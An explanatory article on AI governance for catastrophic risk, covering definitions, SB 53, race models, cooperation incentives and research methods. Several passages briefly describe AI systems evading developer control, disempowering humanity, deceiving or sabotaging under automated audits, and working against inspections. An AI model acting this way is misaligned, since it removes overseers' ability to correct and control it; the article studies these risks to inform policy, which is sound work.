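# Non-technical work on catastrophic AI risk: governance research, policy development and partnerships

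## What counts as non-technical work on catastrophic AI risk?

Non-technical work on catastrophic AI risk is the effort to make disaster from advanced AI less likely by changing what companies, governments and other institutions do. The people who do it study which rules would work, write laws and company policies, broker agreements between rival organisations and campaign in public. Most of them call their field AI governance, meaning the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use AI. *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (2023) uses the term in a business sense, to mean an organisation's ability to direct and monitor its own AI activities. A bank that audits its credit-scoring software practises AI governance in that sense, though the audit has no bearing on catastrophic risk.

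Technical safety research, the counterpart to non-technical work, deals with the models themselves. It involves making them behave as their developers intend, and measuring and monitoring what they do. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) shows its range, from evaluating systems and estimating the risk of losing control of them to verifying that a finished system meets its specification. Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance* (2018), an early research agenda from the University of Oxford, distinguished AI safety, which concerns how developers build AI, from AI governance, which concerns the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it. Many people still use this distinction. In his account, governance tries to give those people the "goals, incentives, worldview, time, training, resources, support, and organizational home" they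 need to act for everyone's benefit.

### Frontier AI and catastrophic risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that run on them. Legislators need a more precise definition. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a survey of the field's vocabulary by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, describes three ways to write one, each with a drawback. Regulators can count the computation used to train a model, but computation is only a proxy for ability, and the relationship between the two may change. They can compare each model with the best existing ones, but then the threshold keeps changing, and older models drop out of the rules while they are still dangerous. Or they can name particular dangerous abilities, but then someone has to foresee those abilities and build tests that detect them. Maas cites a precedent for the difficulty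 with numerical thresholds. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", starting from a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second, and officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), enacted in September 2025, treats a general-purpose model as a frontier model if its training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. The law, whose full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also requires a state department to reconsider the definition every year from 2027. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) instead defines frontier AI by capability, sets no fixed threshold, and includes agents, groups of agents and robots that run on frontier models.

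Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, permanent loss of human control or worse. California's SB 53 sets a much lower threshold. It covers a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A court could recognise an event of this size, and the kinds of conduct on the list are early forms of what worries people about the larger cases.

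Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four routes to those larger cases. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The first route is loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with humanity's and disempower it. The second is misuse, in which malicious or careless people use AI to cause mass harm, for instance by making a biological weapon. The third is war between great powers. Dafoe had earlier suggested that AI could lead to such a war by making a first strike look winnable, or by speeding up a crisis until human leaders cannot manage it. The fourth is authoritarian lock-in, in which a harmful regime or set of values becomes permanent. Dafoe had also suggested how this could happen, with lie detection, ubiquitous sensors and autonomous weapons shifting power from the public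 towards rulers.

Dafoe's list of four differs slightly. It has no separate entry for misuse by rogue actors, and it adds a slower danger, in which competition forces everyone to continually give up things they value for the power they need to keep competing. This can happen without anyone acting maliciously or making a mistake.

Barnett and Scher believe that the current course will probably end in catastrophe, and they regard loss of control as the default result of building superhuman AI soon. Their agenda mostly refers readers to other work for that argument. A reader can use the four headings without sharing their view of how likely catastrophe is. Dafoe wrote that his focus on extreme risks did not necessarily mean he thought them probable. His other reasons included that such risks are often more urgent to anticipate and that markets are less likely to deal with them.

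The two MIRI researchers also list factors that make the four outcomes more likely: racing between companies or states, the spread of powerful AI to many actors, and new technologies the world has not prepared for. Cooperation between countries, strong security at AI projects, an ability to slow or halt development, and research into shaping AI systems' goals make them less likely. Only the last is technical safety research in the usual sense, so anyone who accepts the list has a reason to care about governance, even if they don't share MIRI's pessimism.

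### Two maps of the field

When Dafoe wrote his agenda, he thought scholars were paying the subject almost no attention. He defined the AI governance problem as "devising global norms, policies, and institutions" that give the world its best chance of building and using advanced AI to good effect. He illustrated it with a hypothetical emergency in which a leading laboratory concludes that, with a big push, it could reach superhuman ability within 6 to 24 months in areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research. Nobody knows which abilities will come first or how hard it will be to build them safely. Dafoe asked what the laboratory should do, what advice governments should get, and what international arrangements would keep everyone from rushing. The governance problem is to prepare for that situation and for the other high-stakes effects of advanced AI.

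Dafoe divided the research into three clusters. The technical landscape covers what AI systems could do, when, and whether outsiders could tell a safe system from an unsafe one. AI politics includes how states and companies will compete, when a government would take control of AI research, and what might start or end an international race. Ideal governance covers what values global institutions should serve and what mechanisms would reassure the powerful enough to join. He compared the three to the price and strength of steel, the quarrels among developers, residents and businesses, and the master plan in building a city. Dafoe wanted work on ideal governance to begin while the stakes were still fairly low, partly because rivals cooperate more readily in the present if they can see a long-term arrangement that suits them.

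The field has never been wholly non-technical. Dafoe's governance agenda includes forecasting AI progress and judging how feasible safe systems are.

Maas's *Advanced AI Governance* (2023) sorts the growing literature into three kinds of work by how close each is to a decision. Problem-clarifying work studies how the technology will develop, who will build and deploy it, and what conditions regulators will face. Option-identifying work asks which actors matter, what levers each has, and how others might influence their use. Prescriptive work sets priorities, makes proposals, and gives general advice on writing rules that last. For computer chips, a study of the global supply chain clarifies the problem, an analysis of what chipmakers or exporting states could control identifies options, and a draft licensing scheme is a prescription.

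Maas defined the field as the "study and shaping" of governance systems, which includes people who draft, negotiate and campaign as well as those who do research. His review included studies of today's AI systems and histories of other technologies if they helped with some part of the problem. He found more organised literature on describing the problem than on drafting concrete proposals. He also guessed that the review caught at most 70 percent of the relevant work, because much of it circulates unpublished.

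### What people in the field do

Governance researchers study which norms, policies, laws and institutions would work, and how to get them adopted. They produce papers, forecasts, legal analyses and lists of questions for others to research. Barnett and Scher list about 400 questions, including how governments could monitor known computing facilities for violations of an agreed halt. The researchers work at university institutes, think tanks, nonprofits and some AI companies, and write mainly for one another and for policy staff in governments and companies. Funders push them to write for the policy staff. For example, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving asked in its *Request for Proposals* for AI governance projects, which closed in January 2026, whether any plausible result of a project would have concrete implications for strategy or policy.

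Policy development turns an idea into a text that somebody could adopt, such as a draft bill, a procedure for reporting accidents, or an "if-then commitment", in which a company promises certain safeguards if its model shows a certain ability. The drafting has to be careful, because one subtle loophole can make a whole regulation useless. Lawyers, think-tank staff, civil servants and company policy teams write these texts for the legislators, regulators or executives who must approve them. The work involves less solitary thinking and more meetings than research does, because drafters have to learn who has authority over a decision and what they will accept.

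Partnerships exist to produce things that would carry little weight coming from one organisation, such as a shared safety standard or a common account of the evidence. In a multi-stakeholder partnership, companies, civil society groups and academics, sometimes with governments, work together through a standing body or process. An industry body has only companies as members. The first audience for the result is the members, who have to act on it, and regulators may use it later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence for policymakers, came from a related arrangement between experts and governments. More than 100 independent experts guided it, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, and the experts who wrote it had full discretion over its content.

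Public advocacy tries to influence what voters and politicians are willing to support. Nonprofits, unions and watchdog groups do this work through campaigns, open letters, testimony and media work. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* lists a technology watchdog, a state oversight commission and the Service Employees International Union among the supporters of SB 53, along with several groups that fear AI could go rogue and harm people. MIRI began in technical research but shifted its focus towards policy and communications from mid-2023.

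One document can belong to two of these categories. Barnett and Scher's agenda catalogues research questions and also argues for an international halt to frontier AI development. Using their own judgement, they rate four possible futures and give the halt a low risk of loss of control, misuse and war, better than any of the alternatives. Those ratings are more a statement of their position than a finding, but the research questions are useful even to someone who would rate the futures differently.

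### Three hard cases

Job titles and skills are a poor guide to what belongs to the field. For example, an engineer might use hardware engineering and cryptography to design a way to verify, for a treaty between rival states, where AI chips are and what they are computing. This work changes which agreements states could sign with some confidence that the others will comply, but it doesn't make any AI model safer.

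*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) named this sort of work "technical AI governance" and defined it as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". The paper counts it as part of AI governance but separates it from safety and alignment research, because it does not aim directly at making AI systems safer. Such work can identify a need for action, as when advances in video generation suggest that a wave of deepfakes is coming. It can also inform a choice between policies, or enhance the options by making a previously unenforceable rule enforceable.

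Reuel and colleagues arrange the open problems in a grid. One axis lists what a governor of AI might want to be able to do, such as assess systems, get access to them, verify claims about them or secure them. The other lists what these tasks apply to, namely data, computing hardware, models and deployment. The treaty engineer's problem falls under verification of hardware. Reuel and colleagues stress that solving every problem in the grid would still not solve AI governance. Hardware that reveals a secret training run could also let a state spy on legitimate users, and no tool can settle which countries should have a say in international decisions.

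A lawyer who drafts an AI company's frontier safety framework is the reverse case, because the work takes non-technical skills but the text depends on technical judgement. The framework is the company's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. It centres on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stated safeguards, and a lawyer cannot set those without people who understand the models. Drafting it is still policy development, because it produces a rule for an institution. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, frontier AI governance rested largely on voluntary commitments before California passed SB 53, which covers roughly five to eight companies. The law requires each large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework, and forbids materially false or misleading statements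 about its compliance, so a loosely worded promise is now a legal matter rather than a public relations one.

It is hard to classify the work of an evaluator who builds a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, knowing that a law will cite the test. A developer can use the result to decide whether a model needs more safeguards, which makes the test technical safety research; Singapore AISI puts system evaluations under its first heading, risk assessment. A legislature can use the same result to define the terms of a law. SB 53 refers to "expert-level assistance" with such weapons but prescribes no particular test for it, and lawmakers have previously written rules before the necessary tests existed. interface, a European think tank, summarised a 2024 position paper as warning that the EU's AI Act required developers to evaluate systemic risks for which, in many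 scenarios, evaluations did not yet exist. Coefficient Giving classifies model evaluations as technical AI governance.

Purpose is the most workable criterion here, though some work fits both categories. Building a test is safety research if the test is meant to guide a model's training or release, and technical AI governance if it is meant to give a rule something measurable to refer to. The purpose probably also changes the test's design. A developer's in-house test can rely on staff who know the model well, but a test that triggers legal duties has to give the same result when outsiders run it and stay reliable when the company running it wants to pass.

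### AI ethics and ordinary technology policy

Work on AI ethics deals mostly with harms that people already suffer, such as biased decisions, loss of privacy and misinformation. The law firm Goodwin makes this distinction in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), describing SB 53 as aimed at catastrophic risk rather than these more immediate problems. The two kinds of work differ more in their motives than in their methods. An auditor needs access to a model whether the worry is discrimination or weapons, and people with either concern can use what a company is required to disclose about how it tests its systems. Dafoe, quoted by Maas, has argued for "scalable governance", meaning solutions to pressing problems that will also be relevant to extreme ones later.

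Catastrophic AI risk differs from ordinary technology policy partly in who is responsible for managing it. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, compares frontier AI with self-driving cars. The cars mainly endanger other road users, and traffic safety agencies already exist to deal with that, whereas the harms of frontier AI cross the boundaries between regulators and between countries. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accordingly excludes self-driving cars, robots and drones, although that exclusion gets harder to maintain as companies put frontier models into machines. The technology itself also differs. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) points out that AI "can misuse itself", so AI regulators, unlike traffic regulators, have to plan for a system that works against their inspections.

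Much of the toolkit is nonetheless familiar, including liability law, technical standards, audits and export controls. The problem of timing is familiar too, although fast progress makes it worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, so a government that acts early may entrench ineffective measures, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

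## Why might technical safety research not be enough?

Technical safety research produces methods for making AI systems safer, but someone has to decide to use them, usually a company with competitors. Many governance researchers argue that such a company may do too little for safety even when it knows how to do more.

The argument starts from the cost of safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists expenses such as better data, more testing, studies of a system's likely effects on society, and sometimes research to make sure the system is reliable. A safer product may also perform worse, such as a self-driving car with a capped speed. The largest cost may come from delaying release for extra testing, if the first company to market wins customers who find it hard to switch or gets first pick of scarce chips and researchers.

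The second premise is that part of the harm from an accident falls on outsiders, which economists call a negative externality. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the cars' buyers. An AI disaster could harm many more people. Suppose a company worth $500 billion could spend $10 billion on a precaution that lowers the chance of a $5 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The precaution would save society $50 billion on average. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so the precaution would save the company only $5 billion on average, and a company that cared only about profit would skip it. Lawsuits can't fully correct this, because no company or insurer could pay for the whole loss and future generations can't sue.

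This would be true even of a company with no competitors. Competition adds a third premise, which is that rivals gain when one developer is careful. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take the exchange to suggest that each firm would prefer to slow down only if its rivals do.

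If the three premises hold, developers may underinvest in safety even when they know how to do better. Askell and colleagues call this a collective action problem, because all the companies would be better off if all were careful, yet each expects to gain by cutting corners. They also say the argument could fail because a company that enters a market second can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, which in some markets is worth more than being first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that first-mover advantages can cause premature deployment, but that firms may also wait too long to learn from their rivals' experiments. Whether developers underinvest in safety therefore depends a lot on how much an early lead in AI is worth.

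### A model of the race

Much of the later theory starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, c, at building AI and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

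In the model, a working AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds a rival's success. If a rival builds a working AI, a team gets 1 − e, so at enmity 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Every team knows how to be completely safe (s = 1) and would choose to be if it had no rivals, so all of the risk comes from competition.

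Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. The follower then compares two payoffs:

- If it overtakes, it gets about s − Δ, the chance that its own AI works.
- If it stays behind, it gets s(1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI works multiplied by what that is worth to a loser.

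The follower has no reason to overtake as long as s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. If the leader's safety level is higher than Δ/e, the follower will undercut it. Since safety cannot exceed 1, the leader's safety level is the smaller of 1 and Δ/e, which is the formula in the paper.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. The follower could overtake by lowering its own safety level to 0.2, but its payoff would be 0.2, the same as if it stayed behind (0.4 × 0.5). If enmity halves to 0.25, the leader's safety level rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20 percent, even though the teams know no more about safety than before.

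Armstrong and colleagues also vary the number of teams and what they know. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

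The effect of information about capability surprised the three researchers. A leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its safety to stay ahead, while a team that doesn't know anyone's capability sets its safety level for an average case.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that there is one prize, precautions always slow a team down, and teams choose their safety levels once, with no regulator and no way to make an agreement. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that they also assume a disaster hurts every firm equally. Armstrong and colleagues don't estimate capability or enmity for any real developer, so their percentages show how the incentives work and are not forecasts.

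### What later models change

The result about information can reverse when firms can react to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms keep advancing until they choose to stop. If each sees immediately when the other stops, competition pushes the technology only up to a limit, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see this and stop too. If they find out too slowly, the firms can end up in an equilibrium where neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The two papers deal with different kinds of information, since a firm has a reason to hurry if it knows a rival is close behind and a reason to stop if it knows the rival has stopped.

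A large enough shared danger might restrain companies even without government intervention. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that adjust their speed while safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate. When the risk of disaster is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate risk the firms may either race or pace themselves, and at high risk racing is no longer an equilibrium. Hidden progress inside companies makes restraint harder to sustain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds instead that players may race however large the catastrophe would be. Much of the disagreement is about how much a firm loses by coming second. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the firm that is behind still earns profits, so it has something to protect.

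In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) compares increasing safety research with limiting the speed of AI development. His model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing power they put into capability research would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance of catastrophe to 4.1 percent. Requiring every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, up from 5 percent, would reduce the chance only to 53.6 percent.

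Gan's assumptions account for much of that difference. He took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that five times as much computing power for safety would make safety learning only about 1.6 times as fast. A more optimistic assumption about safety research would give a smaller difference. In his model, labs race mostly because they compete for commercial leadership, and less because each ignores the danger it creates for the others, although the exact split depends on how it is calculated.

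*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that the number of competitors matters. Dividing the same resources among more firms leads them to put less into safety and more into speed. Above a certain number, firms race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) even though they expect reaching it to leave them worse off.

There is less evidence on how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links unsafe choices to a player's position in the race and to how the opponent behaves. Those findings came from exploratory analyses of a short, artificial race. The players who took risks also bore them, so the experiment left out the externality.

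### When rivals cooperate

Askell and colleagues ask what would make it rational for a company to be careful. In their simplest case, two companies each choose to be careful or careless. A company gets a if both are careful, b if only it is careful, c if only it is careless, and d if both are careless. If it thinks the other will be careful with probability p, being careful pays when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

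Each of their five conditions for cooperation changes one part of this inequality.

| Condition | Effect | What can bring it about |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Raises p | Outside visits to labs, published decisions, scrutiny of individual systems |
| Shared upside | Raises a | Joint research, customers who pay more for safer products |
| Low exposure | Raises b | Shared solutions to safety problems, customers who pay more for safer products |
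| Low advantage | Lowers c | Fines, liability, customers who pay less for unsafe products |
| Shared downside | Lowers d | Fines, liability, customers who pay less for unsafe products |

Suppose two companies each get 3 points if both are careful and 1 if both are careless. If only one is careful, it gets 0 and the careless one gets 4. Each company then gets one point more by being careless, whatever the other does, so trust makes no difference. If independent tests let customers see which product is safer, a company that is careless alone might get only 2. Care would then be the better choice for any company that thinks its rival is more likely than not to be careful. A fine of 2 for carelessness, added to the original payoffs, would make care the better choice even for a company with no trust in its rival.

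Institutions can therefore change all five conditions to some extent. Companies can do some of this themselves, within the limits of antitrust law, but they may need a regulator's backing. Askell and colleagues compare two American schemes: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants, and the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. The nuclear scheme has the better reputation, possibly because a government regulator can monitor it and impose real penalties. Other features of a race are harder to change. Armstrong and colleagues think the technology largely determines how much a team gains by taking risks.

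### Problems that would remain without a race

Some dangers, such as misuse, would remain even if the only AI developer were a careful one. A model that reliably does what its user wants will also help a user who wants to do harm, unless something prevents it. Developers can train models to refuse, but this doesn't protect anyone from a model whose developer didn't do this. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, writes that scientists have used AI to produce novel viruses, and calls for several layers of defence before AI-enabled bioweapons become more advanced. Some layers could be outside the model, such as checks on who orders synthetic DNA.

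Another reason is concentration of power. An AI system that obeys perfectly serves whoever controls it, and technical research can't settle who that should be. Askell and colleagues note that a company whose system was suddenly years ahead could use it to undermine competitors or seize resources, and that market pressure and liability might do little to restrain it. Better alignment could even add to the danger, because the people in control could trust the system with more. Some remedies for racing between AI developers could also add to it. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, which would reduce the pressure to neglect safety but leave fewer people in charge of the technology.

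The third problem is that developers may not be required to adopt a technical fix. Askell and colleagues discuss facial recognition, which governments or companies can use to invade privacy or suppress political speech. A developer might prefer to build in safeguards, but if no rule requires them and the developer isn't liable for misuse, the cost may outweigh the benefit. Microsoft called for regulation of the technology for this reason.

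### Objections and replies

Some critics think competition already rewards safety. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, points to results from Petri, an automated auditor designed to provoke deception, sabotage and other bad behaviour in a model. Misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025 even as models became more capable. He reports progress at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but not at xAI, and warns that the trend may not continue as capabilities grow.

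These results are good evidence that companies will work on problems they can measure and customers notice, but weaker evidence about rare catastrophes, which buyers cannot assess beforehand and which may be irreversible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares AI with the drug industry, where companies are under great pressure to be quick but rarely race to the bottom on safety. The market rewards safety in that industry with a lot of help from regulators and courts. Drugs have to pass extensive tests before they can be sold, companies face huge liability if they cut corners, and doctors and patients prefer proven medicines. AI developers lacked most of these checks in 2025, although SB 53 has since supplied some of them for the largest developers.

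Another worry is that acting early may entrench bad rules, which is one side of the evidence dilemma. Askell and colleagues accept that poorly designed regulation can discourage innovation and even increase risk. Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics who warn that intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms. Rinehart draws on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who thought that societies learn what is safe largely through trial and error. On that view, stopping because the next step might be dangerous prevents societies from gaining the knowledge they need to manage the danger.

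Trial and error only works if society can recover from the errors, and after an irreversible catastrophe nobody could apply the lesson. The objection is also stronger against some rules than others. Licence holders have a reason to defend a licensing scheme even after it stops being useful, whereas a duty to publish test results is easier to repeal and adds to the knowledge that Wildavsky valued.

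Describing AI development as a race may also help cause one. Askell and colleagues warn that adversarial rhetoric and treating companies as if they cared only about profit can both become self-fulfilling. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. *Racing to Ruin* shows how this can happen when each firm has little trust that its rival is rational enough ever to stop, which makes racing until disaster the only equilibrium. Two rational firms almost always stop if they have enough of this trust.

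That is a reason to describe the competition carefully, but the incentives would exist even if nobody mentioned them. Public statements can also build trust. After Amodei called in September 2026 for slowing the development of AI capabilities, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Each company can learn from such statements that the others might be willing to slow down, but not whether they will.

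Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that alignment is not enough but disagree about what is missing. They sort views of AI by whether people take seriously its transformative potential, and whether they take seriously the bottlenecks between a new capability and its effects on society. They think many AI executives, and some of the industry's strongest critics, ignore the bottlenecks and so put too much weight on what happens inside AI companies. They think others see the bottlenecks but want to protect existing institutions from change.

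They answer yes to both questions. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, but they expect the speed of its effects to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They want a broad set of defences, with societal resilience at the centre because it is the most neglected. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring this resilience with indicators of how vulnerable a country is to AI-related risks and how well it could cope with and adapt to them.

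Resilience is especially useful against misuse, since it doesn't depend on every developer being careful. It would help much less if people permanently lost control of AI, because there might be no recovery to prepare for. No AI company captures most of the benefit of a better-prepared country, so governments would probably have to pay for much of this work.

The time institutions have to adapt depends partly on whether AI can take over AI research. Kapoor and colleagues report that in their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. They plan to repeat the tests regularly with newer models, because research that speeds itself up could leave institutions much less time.

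## How do governance researchers reach conclusions, and how reliable are their methods?

Governance researchers study questions such as whether competition will make AI developers reckless and how well a prepared society could absorb damage from AI. These questions are mostly about future events, and researchers cannot test a global treaty in a controlled experiment. Instead, they build mathematical models of AI races, compare AI with older technologies, survey experts, play out scenarios, multiply probabilities and score draft laws. These methods are fairly good at exposing overlooked problems and sometimes at ranking options, but much worse at showing how likely a catastrophe is or how much a policy would reduce the danger.

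### Historical comparison

A researcher who compares AI with an older technology picks a case, works out why its rules succeeded or failed, and asks whether the same conditions hold for AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, do this with nuclear power. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first large-scale use of two techniques for calculating how likely a complex engineered system is to fail catastrophically. In one, analysts start from a disaster such as core damage and work backwards through the component failures and human errors that could combine to cause it. In the other, they start from an event such as a loss of coolant and trace what happens depending on whether each safety system works. By assigning a probability to every branch, they can calculate the probability of a disaster for the whole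 plant. The aerospace and chemical industries later refined these techniques, and regulators adopted them.

Jackson and colleagues conclude that the techniques need a lot of adaptation for AI, because analysts must know in advance most of the ways a system can fail. Engineers can list the ways a pump breaks, but a large language model works in open-ended settings, its reasoning is opaque, and its errors can look like correct answers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes a similar mismatch at an earlier stage. Safety standards usually start from a product's intended use. The maker of a medical device can specify that use, but people use frontier models in many ways the developer never planned.

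Choosing which case to compare AI with is harder. Someone who starts from nuclear reactors will probably look for an acceptable level of risk and a regulator to enforce it, while someone who starts from chemical weapons or landmines will look for a ban, since those treaties treat some risks as intolerable at any level. Researchers can't determine from history alone which precedent AI resembles more.

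Comparisons with other fields are safer when they are narrow. Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop of 22 experts, some of whom pointed to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which exists because companies hesitated to share safety data directly with regulators. Borrowing that idea assumes only that AI companies are also reluctant to report their mistakes to a regulator. The experts also discussed a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which brings together the results of independently built climate models. They liked its structure but noted failures that can be just as useful to someone designing an AI equivalent: governments had put political pressure on the panel's consensus process, and its reports had tended to understate the pace of climate change.

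### Expert surveys

Surveys are a quick way to find out where specialists already agree. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 practices that leading AI companies might adopt, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They ran the survey in spring 2023, weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Fifty-one experts responded, a high rate for a survey in this field (55.4 percent), and half of them finished within 11 minutes.

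On average, 85.2 percent of respondents somewhat or strongly agreed with each proposed practice, and only 4.6 percent disagreed. Support reached 98 percent for several practices, including tests for dangerous capabilities, audits of models by outside organisations, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The least popular proposal, that companies should notify one another before deploying powerful models, still had a slightly positive average score of 0.4. These results were useful in 2023, when the industry had no settled best practices, because they showed that even people inside the companies accepted outside audits in principle.

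But such broad agreement is probably due in large part to the wording. A statement that companies should commission outside audits leaves open who pays the auditors, what they can see and what happens if the model fails. Schuett and colleagues suspected that more specific statements would have won less support. A quarter of those who rated the practice "enterprise risk management" answered "I don't know", and the team concluded that it should have explained the term better.

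Survey results also depend on who takes part. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that they had probably favoured experts they already knew, and that the people who replied may have differed from those who didn't. Company employees gave higher ratings on average (1.54) than academics (1.16), a statistically significant difference. However, the test pooled all the ratings and counted up to 50 answers from one person as separate observations, which makes the evidence from 25 company employees and 13 academics look stronger than it is. The researchers found no significant differences between the groups on individual practices.

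Ratings also don't reveal people's reasons, but open questions can. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, interviewed 24 specialists and surveyed 16 people online while building a tool for comparing AI policies. They recruited the interviewees through their own networks, and most were based in the United States, so the answers can't measure expert opinion in general, but the reasons were still informative. Several interviewees warned that a law's effects depend on funding and enforcement as well as its text. A survey respondent who claimed expertise in national security urged the team to drop that subject because the tool's errors would be unacceptable there, but the team kept it.

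### Scenarios and games

In scenario work, researchers describe several different futures and ask what would have to be true for each to last. The four futures that Barnett and Scher rated by their own judgement are an example:

- **Off Switch and Halt:** countries build the means to stop frontier AI development, and eventually use it. The risk of a permanent bad regime is medium, and the risks of loss of control, misuse and war are low.
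- **US National Project:** the US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. Misuse is a low risk, but the other three are high.
- **Light-Touch:** companies continue with little government intervention. Loss of control and misuse are high risks, and the other two are medium.
- **Threat of Sabotage:** countries hold one another back by threatening to sabotage rival projects. War is a high risk, misuse is low, and the other two are medium.

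The most useful part of this exercise is the search for preconditions. Barnett and Scher point out that the sabotage scenario largely requires AI projects to be secure enough to keep their technology from terrorists, but not secure enough to stop rival states from watching and disrupting them. A reader who distrusts the ratings can still check whether that condition holds. The ratings are harder to use because the low scores for a halt seem to apply to one that governments have already managed to enforce, while the difficulty of achieving it is listed separately as a drawback. Anyone choosing a strategy would also need to know what happens if an attempted halt fails.

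Researchers also run games, in which the players can surprise one another. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) draw lessons in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, which they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides up its research effort without knowing what the others have chosen. A facilitator then decides what happens, sometimes by rolling a die. Play leads towards "radically transformative AI", the most advanced technology in the game.

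In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy this technology the choice to wait. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, although many players knew the risks well and had discussed them during the game. Teams playing companies often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. The losing side in a race often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to coordinate, and in some games a pause before the most advanced stage prevented a catastrophe.

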